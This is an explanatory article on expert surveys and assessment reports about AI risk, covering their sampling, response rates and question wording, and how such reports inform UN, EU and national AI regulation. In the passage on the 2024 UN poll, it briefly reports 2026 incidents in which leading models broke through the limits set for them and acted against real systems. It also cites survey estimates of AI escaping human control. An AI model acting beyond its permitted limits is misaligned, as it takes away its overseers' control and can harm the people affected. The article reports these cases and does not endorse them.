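# Expert surveys and expert reports on AI risk, and how they inform international regulation

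## What expert surveys and expert reports are, and who uses them

Expert surveys and expert reports on AI risk collect what specialists know and believe about the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) may do. In an expert survey, specialists answer a questionnaire separately. For an expert report, a panel of specialists reviews the existing research and agrees on a summary. Governments, the United Nations (UN) and the European Union (EU) draw on both when they make rules for AI.

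Regulators of medicines or aircraft can usually work from trial results and accident records. For advanced AI, such evidence is thin and arrives late. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision). Lawmakers have already had to catch up with this technology once. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an AI law in 2021, and legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models while they were considering the proposal, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act*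 (2025, last updated October 2026).

Expert judgement can partly make up for missing data while better data accumulate. Its value depends on whether the people asked are representative of the wider group of experts, and on how much evidence their agreement provides. Ten specialists who have all read the same three papers may agree completely, but together they may still have only the evidence in those papers.

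### Six forms of expert opinion

In the simplest form, the one-round survey, organisers send every participant the same questions once and count the answers, as the UN did in its 2024 poll of AI experts. These surveys are cheap and can reach thousands of people, and organisers can compare results across years if they keep the wording the same. But counting answers doesn't capture the reasons behind them, and respondents don't find out what they have overlooked.

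A Delphi study collects experts' reasons as well as their answers. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s to get forecasts from specialists without the effects of rank and force of personality in a meeting. The organisers send the experts a questionnaire, then share a summary of the answers and arguments with the names removed. Each expert then answers again and may revise. After the last round, the organisers apply a consensus criterion, a numerical rule for deciding whether the experts agree, such as requiring 70% to choose the same option. A 2026 Delphi study with 272 experts is the main example in the field of AI. Answers may converge because the experts learned from one another or because dissenters grew tired of disagreeing, and readers can't tell which from the final percentages.

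Members of a forecasting panel repeatedly make predictions that the organisers can later check against events. The organisers can then test calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 20% chance, about one in five should occur. Some panels include superforecasters, people whose predictions were unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments. Calibration can be tested only on questions that events will settle within a reasonable time, so a panel can build up a record on next year's cyberattacks but not on human extinction.

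An assessment report is a review of existing research that a panel of experts writes jointly for governments. The International AI Safety Report is one, with contributions from more than 100 experts and no specific policy recommendations. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says that governments need such assessments to take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed. Assessments can also become outdated. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. By July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body, reported over a billion weekly users of conversational AI, though some of the difference may come from counting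 different things.

Some expert bodies give advice as well as assessments. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended several measures, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and an exchange for technical standards. Its members added that "no member is expected to endorse every single point" in the document, so readers cannot tell from the text which members endorsed which points.

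A signed statement is a short text that everyone who signs it endorses in full. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed it. The list of signatures doesn't show what share of experts agree, because nobody knows how many people read the text and declined to sign, or would have declined had they seen it.

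The sixth form is the open consultation, in which anyone with an interest in a draft or a question can comment. Companies, charities and affected groups can point out costs and loopholes that the drafters missed. But organisations with paid policy staff write more submissions than those without, so the number of comments supporting a view is a poor guide to how many people hold it.

In practice, these forms draw on one another. The UN advisory body consulted over 2,000 experts and stakeholders in five months before writing its report, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The body published the results of the 2024 poll as an annex to the report. Bengio and colleagues used scenarios and forecasts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and from the Forecasting Research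 Institute.

| Form | Questions it can help answer | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| One-round survey | Which risk comes first; how likely experts think a harm is | Why respondents answered as they did; whether they are right |
| Delphi study | Which risk comes first; which measures experts expect to work; who, in their view, should act | Whether agreement came from better reasons or from social pressure |
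| Forecasting panel | How likely a harm is by a stated date | Accuracy on distant or unprecedented events; what anyone ought to do |
| Assessment report | What is happening; which measures have research behind them | How many experts hold each view; answers to questions nobody has studied |
| Signed statement | Which risk or action the signatories want governments to put first | What share of all experts agree |
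| Open consultation | Whether a measure is workable; who objects, and on what grounds | How common any view is |

The question of who should act differs from the other four because it is normative, meaning that it concerns values or duties. Experts who disagree about whether chatbots help novices make a biological weapon have an empirical disagreement, which evidence could settle. No experiment could settle whether the developer or the state should pay for preventing that harm. Experts can still inform a normative choice, for example by working out who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, but their training gives them no special authority over the choice itself.

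### How to read a survey figure

An invented example can explain the basic statistical terms. Suppose a ministry wants to know how likely AI researchers think a catastrophic outcome is. Each study sets its own threshold for what counts as catastrophic, so the ministry must first choose one. It chooses an event in which AI causes at least one million deaths within ten years. Its sampling frame, the list of people from which it draws its invitations, is the 50 speakers at a conference. It invites all 50, and ten answer.

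The response rate, the share of invited people who answered, is 20%. If five of the invitations bounced and the ministry leaves them out, the rate is ten out of 45, or 22%. Both figures are correct, but a reader comparing two surveys needs to know whether each rate includes bounced invitations.

The ten answers, in per cent, are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 10, 25 and 50. The mean is their sum, 100, divided by ten, which is 10%. The median is the middle value when the answers are in order. With ten answers, it is halfway between the fifth and the sixth, which is 3%. A newspaper could truthfully report either number as what the average expert believes. Seven of the ten respondents gave a figure below the mean, because the two largest answers raise it. If the highest answer had been 90% instead of 50%, the mean would have risen to 14%, but the median would still have been 3%.

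Suppose the 40 people who did not answer found the question far-fetched and would all have said 1%. Across all 50 speakers, the mean would then be 2.8% and the median 1%, compared with the 10% and 3% that the ministry is about to publish. This distortion is called self-selection, and it arises when people with certain views are more likely to take part. It can also make the estimates too low, if worried researchers are the ones too busy to reply. A bigger survey does not fix the problem, because 5,000 invitations that attract the same kind of respondent produce the same error in a result that looks more precise.

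Even if everyone invited to a survey responded, the sampling frame (the list from which invitees are drawn) could still exclude relevant experts. A list of conference speakers, for example, leaves out the hospital engineer who sees AI systems fail every week and the researcher who could not get a visa.

### What international regulation consists of

"International regulation" of AI is a loose name for several kinds of text that have different authors and vary widely in how binding they are, since no world legislature makes rules for AI.

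At the UN, the member states decide. The General Assembly, in which each state has one vote, passes resolutions that generally do not bind governments. In 2025 it adopted *Terms of reference and modalities* (resolution 79/325) without a vote, creating the scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military matters. The Dialogue has no power to make rules. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part in the first meeting in Geneva in July 2026, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The analysis found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China (the main bloc of developing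 countries), Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights. Silence in a short speech is weak evidence of opposition, but the split suggests that governments disagree partly about values, which more science would not resolve.

Summit declarations come from the governments that attend and choose to endorse them. AI summits have taken place at Bletchley Park in Britain (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted the nonbinding New Delhi declaration; CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* reports more than 90. A declaration can still have practical consequences. For example, the International AI Safety Report exists because governments at Bletchley Park asked for it.

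The EU's AI Act is binding law, backed by fines. The European Commission proposed it, and the European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, amended and passed it. The Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk for AI systems and lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Following the code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate tool for compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

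Technical standards are detailed specifications for testing, documenting or managing a product. They are drafted by committees of specialists, many of whom work for the companies concerned. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national standards bodies then vote on the draft. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted 117 AI standards from the main international bodies by mid-2024, up from three in 2018, and noted that these bodies share no agreed definition of words such as "fairness" and "safety". In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and published in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the law. Following the code of practice gives no such presumption. According to the European Parliament briefing, the two European standards committees, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and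 legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because the standards did not exist. The first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

National parliaments make most binding law, and they borrow from each other. Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026) groups it with laws that follow an approach the EU pioneered, in which requirements such as testing and human oversight increase with the damage a system could cause. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* describes Latin America as also following the EU model. A parliament that copies a risk category also adopts the judgement of the experts behind it, who may never have considered conditions in that country.

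Many governments have had little part in any of this. The UN advisory body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the Bletchley declaration. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none.

### From the first surveys to the UN panel's report

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups of AI specialists in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352. The OECD and the G20 group of large economies adopted AI principles in 2019, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. In 2023, Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey, with 2,778 respondents. The UN Secretary-General convened the advisory body that October, and governments met at Bletchley Park in November. The EU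 published the AI Act in July 2024. That September, the advisory body delivered its final report, and UN member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, followed by the EU's code of practice in July and resolution 79/325 on 26 August. The second International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March and released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue began in Geneva.

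## Choosing whom to ask, and allowing for those who did not answer

Nobody licenses AI experts or keeps a register of them, so anyone who surveys them must first build a sampling frame, and in doing so decides who counts as an expert. An engineer who trains models, a lawyer who advises a ministry and a retired general may all know something useful about AI risk, but a single sampling frame rarely includes all three.

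### Where organisers find their experts

Surveys often find respondents through research papers, which list names and often email addresses. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected about 21,800 names for an October 2023 survey. Everyone on the list had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal, so nobody could join merely by claiming expertise. This method leaves out engineers who build AI products but don't publish, researchers whose employers keep results private, and most people who study AI's effects on courts, hospitals or elections. Grace's team also caution that AI researchers may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect how AI develops.

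In 2024, a team at University College London surveyed a broader group for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). They took names from arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers, often before a journal has reviewed them. They found 43,325 papers in four AI-related categories, with 165,226 authors in total, and invited 99,516 of these people, chosen at random. The list includes scientists from other fields who use AI tools, social scientists who study AI, and more people outside universities. Of those who responded, 23% worked in industry or the public sector. But a student who helped with one paper counts as much as the head of a laboratory, and about one respondent in twenty said their job involved AI only slightly or not at all. The papers and the questionnaire were in English, so the survey missed researchers who publish only in Chinese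 or Spanish.

The UN drew on policy networks for its 2024 poll. A network can reach a human-rights lawyer or a trade official who would never appear in conference proceedings, but it misses people whom the organisers and their acquaintances don't know. Asking respondents to suggest colleagues (snowball sampling) only partly helps, since colleagues tend to share interests.

Some organisers also let experts put themselves forward. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited the 272 participants in their Delphi study through emails to a database of experts, nominations by participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Applicants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. These requirements screen for knowledge, but people's motives can still affect who applies.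 A qualified sceptic who thinks rating AI risks over three rounds is a waste of time is unlikely to fill in the form, and Saeri and colleagues warn that self-nominated experts may be more concerned about AI than experts in general.

Two surveys in 2026 questioned people who deal with AI as a government concern. For one of them, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national-security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July. Most (87%) had served in the US government. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports that 72% put misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, among the three greatest AI threats to the country, and 51% included automated disinformation. The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains in 2032. The median estimate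 of the chance that AI will be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Respondents agreed far more about nuclear weapons, with 96% saying that a human must make any decision to use them. Of those who gave both an estimate of the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe and the highest risk they found acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that limit.

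The sample size could not keep the group from being overly biased in either direction, although the retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write in a foreword that it was designed to do so. The institute found its respondents through professional contacts and their suggestions, and 85% already worked on AI risks and opportunities. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that the sample may overrepresent people who see AI as an important policy issue. The national-security community also includes officers who seldom think about AI, but they are probably not among the 111 respondents. All the respondents are based in the United States.

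The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign-policy experts what they expect by 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 80% expect AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% think that domestic regulators and courts will keep up with the technology. More than 70% see a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. Respondents consider an agreement between the United States and China the most likely route to binding rules. Nearly 70% expect the leading AI laboratories to be the most powerful non-state actors, and 68% expect productivity gains to go mainly to advanced economies or a few private actors. Respondents are split on who will be able to build the most capable models, with 46% expecting a handful of actors and 54% expecting dozens of states and other groups.

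Foreign-policy specialists are well placed to judge whether Washington and Beijing will sign an agreement. Brandt and Segal suggest, however, that the 46–54 split reflects disagreement about whether ever larger models and more computing power will keep improving AI, a technical question on which diplomatic experience is little help. Their article doesn't explain how the Council chose the 350 respondents or how many others declined, so readers can't tell which wider group the percentages describe.

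### Sizes and response rates

The table compares the number of completed questionnaires with the number of people invited, where the organisers published both. A dash marks a missing figure. The second UN survey, an "opportunity scan" in August 2024, covered only AI's benefits.

| Survey | Invited | Completed | Completed, as share of invited | From outside Europe and North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
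| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 20,066 | 2,650 | 13% | – |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 | 5,318 | 5% | At most about 35% |
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, risk poll, May 2024 | – | 348 | – | At least 46% by nationality, 40% by residence |
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, opportunity scan, August 2024 | Over 1,000 | 121 | At most 12% | At least 48% by nationality |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | 826 in the two channels they tracked | 163 of these (272 took part in all) | 20% of these | 21% |
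| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 2026 | 350 | 111 | 32% | None |
| Brandt and Segal, 2026 | – | 350 | – | – |

Some of these rates differ from the published ones. The University College London team state a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 completed it (5.3% of those invited), and the team analysed 4,260 of these (4.3%), keeping only people who had recorded their consent. Grace's team report 15%, counting all 2,778 people who answered at least one question and leaving out 1,607 invitations that bounced or failed. The conference survey's response rate was about twice the arXiv survey's on the published figures, and about two and a half times when both are counted in the same way.

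Neither rate is unusual for a large survey. Grace's team cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys that invited more than 20,000 people was about 10%. Payment probably explains part of the difference between the two AI surveys, since Grace's team offered it and the London team did not. Before the main mailing, Grace's team offered $50 to one random group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, though in some countries people could only direct the money to charity.

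The national-security survey has the highest response rate in the table, but its organisers invited people from their own professional networks. The high rate reflects those connections and doesn't make the list of invitees any more representative.

Regional shares also depend on whether respondents who did not name a country are counted. In the arXiv survey, the 714 respondents who worked in low- and middle-income countries made up 17% of everyone analysed, or 19% of the 3,765 who named a country. Of these 714, 60% worked in China or India, and fewer than 300 worked in the other 45 countries in the group.

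### The UN's poll of May 2024

The UN sought a more even spread of regions in its AI Risk Global Pulse Check, which the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology ran from 13 to 25 May 2024 at the advisory body's request. The office started with its own contacts and those of the advisory body, including people who had attended the body's meetings on subjects such as health, education and security. While the poll was open, the office kept inviting people from regions that discussions of AI often overlook, using referrals from early respondents and regional networks. It did not publish the number of invitations, so outsiders cannot calculate a response rate.

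The 348 respondents came from 68 countries and included 191 men, 155 women and two non-binary people. By nationality, half belonged to the Western European and Others Group, a UN bloc that also includes the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye. By residence, the bloc's share was 57%, because 38 respondents from other regions lived in one of its countries, while 15 of its nationals lived outside it. In the results, a Kenyan professor at a Canadian university would count as African, though it is debatable whether that person's answers reflect conditions in Kenya.

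Respondents rated how concerned they were, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), that harm in each of 14 areas would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. An expert who thought a harm was already severe but stable could therefore reasonably give it a low score. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published these results, in which "Western group" means the UN bloc.

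| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned | Men | Women | Western group | Other regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 78% | 4.02 | 4.43 | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| State use of AI in armed conflict | 75% | 4.05 | 4.20 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from control and ownership of AI | 74% | 3.95 | 4.28 | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% | 4.01 | 4.06 | 4.00 | 4.05 |
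| Discrimination or disenfranchisement | 67% | 3.61 | 4.21 | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| State use that harms individuals | 65% | 3.70 | 3.98 | 3.80 | 3.85 |
| Human rights violations | 61% | 3.49 | 4.12 | 3.70 | 3.86 |
| Inaccurate AI output in critical fields | 58% | 3.50 | 3.97 | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Corporate use that harms customers | 61% | 3.48 | 3.92 | 3.54 | 3.83 |
| Violation of intellectual property | 54% | 3.43 | 3.72 | 3.49 | 3.62 |
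| Environmental harm | 55% | 3.29 | 3.83 | 3.51 | 3.57 |
| Harm to labour | 52% | 3.37 | 3.53 | 3.36 | 3.54 |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI | 42% | 3.01 | 3.26 | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 2.88 | 3.16 | 3.04 | 2.98 |

On a separate question about AI harms overall, 71% were concerned or very concerned. Half said their concern had risen in the previous three months, and almost nobody said it had fallen. Most expected AI's technical development (74%) and use (89%) to speed up. Of the 188 people who gave a meaningful answer when asked who was most at risk, 46 named the global South and 43 named marginalised communities.

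Women gave higher average ratings than men in all 14 areas. The gap was smallest for malicious use by non-state actors (0.05 points) and largest for human rights violations (0.63). Respondents from outside the Western group were more concerned in 12 of the 14 areas, but that comparison combines regions with very different views. Average overall concern was 4.26 among African respondents, 3.93 in the Western group and 3.79 among Asia-Pacific respondents. Latin Americans, of whom only 30 took part, rated harm to labour at 3.96, compared with 3.37 among Asia-Pacific respondents. An organiser who meets a target for experts "from outside Europe and North America" by inviting people from a single region could therefore find average concern above or below the Western group's, depending on the region.

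Technical background seemed to matter little. The 127 people who reported expertise in training or developing AI had an average overall concern of 3.95, against 4.00 for everyone else. Most of this small difference arises because men were less concerned than women, and about two-thirds of the technical group were men, compared with half of the others. Technical men were slightly more concerned than other men (3.89 against 3.82), while technical women were slightly less concerned than other women (4.07 against 4.17). If the technical group had contained the same proportion of women as the rest, its average would have been about 3.98.

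The 18 months these figures cover ended in November 2025. The two lowest-ranked risks in the table both concern AI systems that act on their own, though one in six of the respondents who were very concerned about such unintended harms predicted that AI agents would have some of the most surprising or significant effects by 2025. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that several incidents came to light in July and August 2026 in which leading models broke through the limits set for them and acted against real systems. This was after the 18 months had ended, so the incidents don't prove the 2024 respondents wrong. But a regulator who set priorities today from the 2024 ranking would put this kind of harm last.

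### When the mix of respondents decides the ranking

In the Pulse Check, inequality ranked just above malicious use by non-state actors. Men put the two in the opposite order, rating malicious use at 4.01 and inequality at 3.95. Women rated them at 4.06 and 4.28. The combined result therefore depends on how many women are in the sample. If *w* is the proportion of women, and everyone else is a man, the averages are:

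- malicious use: 4.01 + 0.05*w*
- inequality: 3.95 + 0.33*w*

The average ratings for inequality and malicious use are equal when 0.06 = 0.28*w*, where *w* is the share of respondents who are women, so *w* is about 0.21. Inequality ranks higher than malicious use only when the share is above that. Women made up about 45% of the Pulse Check, which gives inequality 4.10 and malicious use 4.03. In the arXiv survey, 18% of respondents were women. With that share in the Pulse Check, and men's and women's average ratings unchanged, malicious use would lead by 4.02 to 4.01.

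The crossing point is uncertain. Rounding in the published averages alone could put it anywhere from about 18% to 25%. Chance adds more uncertainty. Individual ratings in the poll typically differed from the average by about one point, so even a random sample of 348 people would leave a margin of about 0.1 points either side of each average, which is larger than the gap between the two risks' averages.

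Which of these gender mixes is correct depends on whom the survey should represent. A sample with few women may accurately describe AI researchers as they are now, but it is a poor sample for learning which harms people with different experiences can foresee. The organisers cannot use a statistical method to decide whom to represent, so they should make that choice before they send the invitations and state it in the report.

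The two unintended harms would rank last whatever the mix of men and women, or of respondents inside and outside the Western group, because each of these groups put them last. A ministry could safely report that, in May 2024, respondents were less concerned about unintended actions by AI systems than about the other 12 areas. It should treat inequality and malicious use as tied, and publish the averages for each group so that readers can test other combinations.

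### Allowing for people who did not answer

Self-selection can distort a result even when the list is perfect. Suppose organisers invite 1,000 experts, 250 of whom are worried about AI. If 20% of the worried experts answer but only 10% of the rest do, the organisers receive 50 worried replies and 75 others. They would report that 40% of experts are worried, although the true figure is 25%.

The calculation also works in reverse. Let *p* be the share of respondents who are worried, and *k* the number of times likelier a worried expert is to answer than an unworried one. The true share among everyone invited is then:

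*p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*))

With *p* = 0.4 and *k* = 2, the true share is 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.2), or 25%. If *k* is 3, it falls to 18%. If worried experts are half as likely to answer as the others, *k* is 0.5 and the true share rises to 57%.

Organisers rarely know *k*, the response rate of people who hold a view divided by that of people who don't, but they can work out how large it would have to be to overturn a majority. If a share *p* of respondents hold the view, the people who hold it are a minority of those invited when *k* exceeds *p* / (1 − *p*). In the Pulse Check, 71% were concerned about AI harms overall, so *k* would have to exceed about 2.4. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, 54% expected the ability to build the most capable models to spread widely, so *k* would only have to exceed about 1.2, a difference that a newsworthy subject line could produce. The first majority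 therefore deserves more weight than the second. Neither calculation accounts for experts who were not invited.

The response rate limits how wrong the result can be, although it doesn't appear in the formula. In the example, 875 of the 1,000 experts did not answer, and 40% of those who did were worried. The true share would be 5% if none of the others were worried and 92.5% if all of them were. With an 80% response rate and the same 40% among respondents, it would be between 32% and 52%. No large survey of AI researchers has come near that rate, so survey organisers have to look for other evidence about the people who did not answer.

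### Checks on non-response

The best time to deal with the problem is before anyone replies. Grace's team kept their invitation vague so that strong feelings about AI risk would not influence who opened the questionnaire. But an invitation still shows who sent it. O'Donovan's team point out that the survey belongs to a series run by an organisation focused on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), and some recipients may have known this.

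Organisers can compare early responders with late ones, on the assumption that people who answer only after several reminders resemble those who never answer. If 45% of the first responders are worried but only 30% of those who needed three reminders, the people who never answered may be less worried still. The comparison needs no extra data, but organisers can't verify the assumption. Someone who replied late because of a holiday may have little in common with someone who deleted every email. The comparison also depends on how long the survey was open. Most people on Grace's list received their invitation on 15 October 2023, and the survey closed on 24 October, so the slowest of them replied at most nine days after the quickest. The national-security survey stayed open for 11 weeks while AI and the debate about it moved quickly, and its organisers acknowledge that answers may have varied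 with the date. In such a survey, a difference between early and late responders might reflect the news rather than the type of person.

A second check compares respondents with the full invitation list on traits the organisers already know, such as country, employer or place of publication. Grace's team found that most groups responded at similar rates and saw no sign of bias large enough to affect the results much. They also asked how much respondents had thought about the future of AI before the survey. Only 10.3% had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, which makes it unlikely that committed campaigners dominated the sample. This is useful evidence, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for the people who didn't answer. Comparing known traits also can't detect differences of opinion that those traits don't predict, and two professors with the same age,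 country and publication record can disagree completely about AI risk.

If a group is over- or underrepresented, organisers can reweight the answers by dividing the group's share of the target population by its share of the sample and multiplying each member's answer by the result. To make the Pulse Check match a profession in which 18% are women, each woman's answer would count as 0.40 and each man's as 1.49. Such unequal weights would reduce precision, with the 346 men and women providing only about as much statistical information as 268 equally weighted people.

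Reweighting also needs a reliable description of the target population, and none exists for AI experts. It can't make up for very small groups, because giving more weight to 13 people from Eastern Europe adds no information about the region's other experts. It also assumes that the people in each group who answered resemble those who didn't. If worried women are more likely to reply than unworried women, giving every woman more weight increases the resulting error.

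The most direct check is to telephone a small random sample of the people who didn't answer and ask each one a single question. Suppose that, in the example above, the organisers choose 50 of the 875 silent experts and persuade 40 to talk, of whom nine (22.5%) are worried. Applying the original 40% to the eighth of the list that answered, and 22.5% to the rest, gives a total of about 25%, which is correct. Ten people have still refused, and 40 answers leave a wide margin of error, but the organisers now have some direct evidence about the people who stayed silent.

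## Wording the questions

People can draw the wrong conclusion even from a survey with a perfect sample if they misread its questions. In October 2023, AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a median chance of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad. In mid-2024, researchers in a University College London survey named the one thing that most worried them about AI, and only 3.4% of their answers concerned existential risk. These results are compatible, though supporters of strict rules can quote the first and opponents the second, because a researcher can give such an outcome a 5% chance and still worry more about something else.

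### Two surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, the research group in Berkeley, California, behind the first survey, has used almost the same questions in each round since 2016. The 2023 round, including the advance notice, ran from 5 to 24 October. Respondents answer most questions with a probability or a date. To keep the questionnaire to about 16 minutes, the organisers put most questions to only a random subset of respondents.

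Nearly all respondents answered two questions that mention extinction. In one, they assumed that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other was directly about extinction, and each respondent saw one of three versions. Grace and colleagues also asked roughly half the sample how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years.

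O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran their survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They borrowed several questions from surveys of people in the UK so that they could compare researchers with the public. They also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. They found no dominant worry. Malicious use came first (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came 16th, with about 126 answers.

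Both surveys are now historical evidence. They record what researchers thought in 2023 and 2024, and AI has changed a great deal since.

### Why both results can be true

Suppose a researcher believes that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and a 95% chance of flooding the next election with fake videos. She would write 5% if a survey organiser asked for the probability of extinction, but she might well name the fake videos if asked for her main worry, because they are close and almost certain. Both answers would be honest, but a reader couldn't work out either one from the other.

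The AI Impacts respondents answered in much the same way. Of the 1,345 who rated the 11 scenarios, 86% thought that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh by extreme concern, even though the group's median estimate of the chance of extinction was at least 5%. These ratings are ambiguous too, as Grace and colleagues point out, because a scenario may deserve concern for being likely, disastrous, or both.

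Some organisers ask experts whether they agree with a statement, which produces different figures again. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguists in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

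| Survey | What respondents did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Gave a probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median of 5% or 10% |
| University College London, 2024 | Named the one thing that most worried them | 3.4% of answers named existential risk |
| *Why do Experts Disagree*, 2025 | Agreed or disagreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed |
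| Computational linguists, 2022 | Agreed or disagreed that an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible | 36% agreed |

The researcher who worries about fake videos could have answered all four surveys without changing her views. She would have counted toward the 78%, and perhaps toward the 36%, depending on whether she calls a 5% chance "plausible". The London survey would have counted her under misinformation.

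### Sorting the answers to an open question

An open question lets respondents raise matters that the organisers never considered. Researchers must then sort the answers into categories, which is called coding. The London team tried software first but found it unhelpful, so one researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, which the team discussed and reduced to 51. Each answer could have up to three codes. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the primary coder, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Karanam adds that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI (whether it will do what people want).

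The team counted four related worries separately from existential risk: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). With existential risk, these add up to 12.0%. An answer with two of the codes counts twice in that sum, so the share of answers with at least one of the five codes could be anywhere from 4.0% to 12.0%.

The true share is probably nearer the top of this range, because the categories seem to overlap little. The team reports that nearly 25% of answers had at least one of four codes about how people use AI, and the separate shares of those four add up to 26.8%. If the five categories about advanced AI overlap to a similar degree, they would cover about 11% of answers.

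Some of these answers have little to do with catastrophe. The published example for "advanced AI" is "I think the most interesting one is AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most tasks. But the example for "disempowerment" is about humans losing power as AI systems become more capable, which is close to what AI Impacts included in its extinction question. The 12% could also exclude some catastrophes, because an answer about terrorists using AI to make a virus would probably have been counted under malicious use.

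Other groupings would change the ranking as well. The table adds up the London team's published shares under four possible headings.

| Possible heading | Categories combined | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| How people use AI | Malicious use, misuse, overuse, uncritical use | 26.8% |
| Who owns AI and profits from it | Power concentration, inequality, profit-driven development, tech companies | 13.0% |
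| Deception | Misinformation, manipulation, fraud, AI content that people can't tell from human content | 12.3% |
| Advanced AI beyond human control | Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety, disempowerment | 12.0% |

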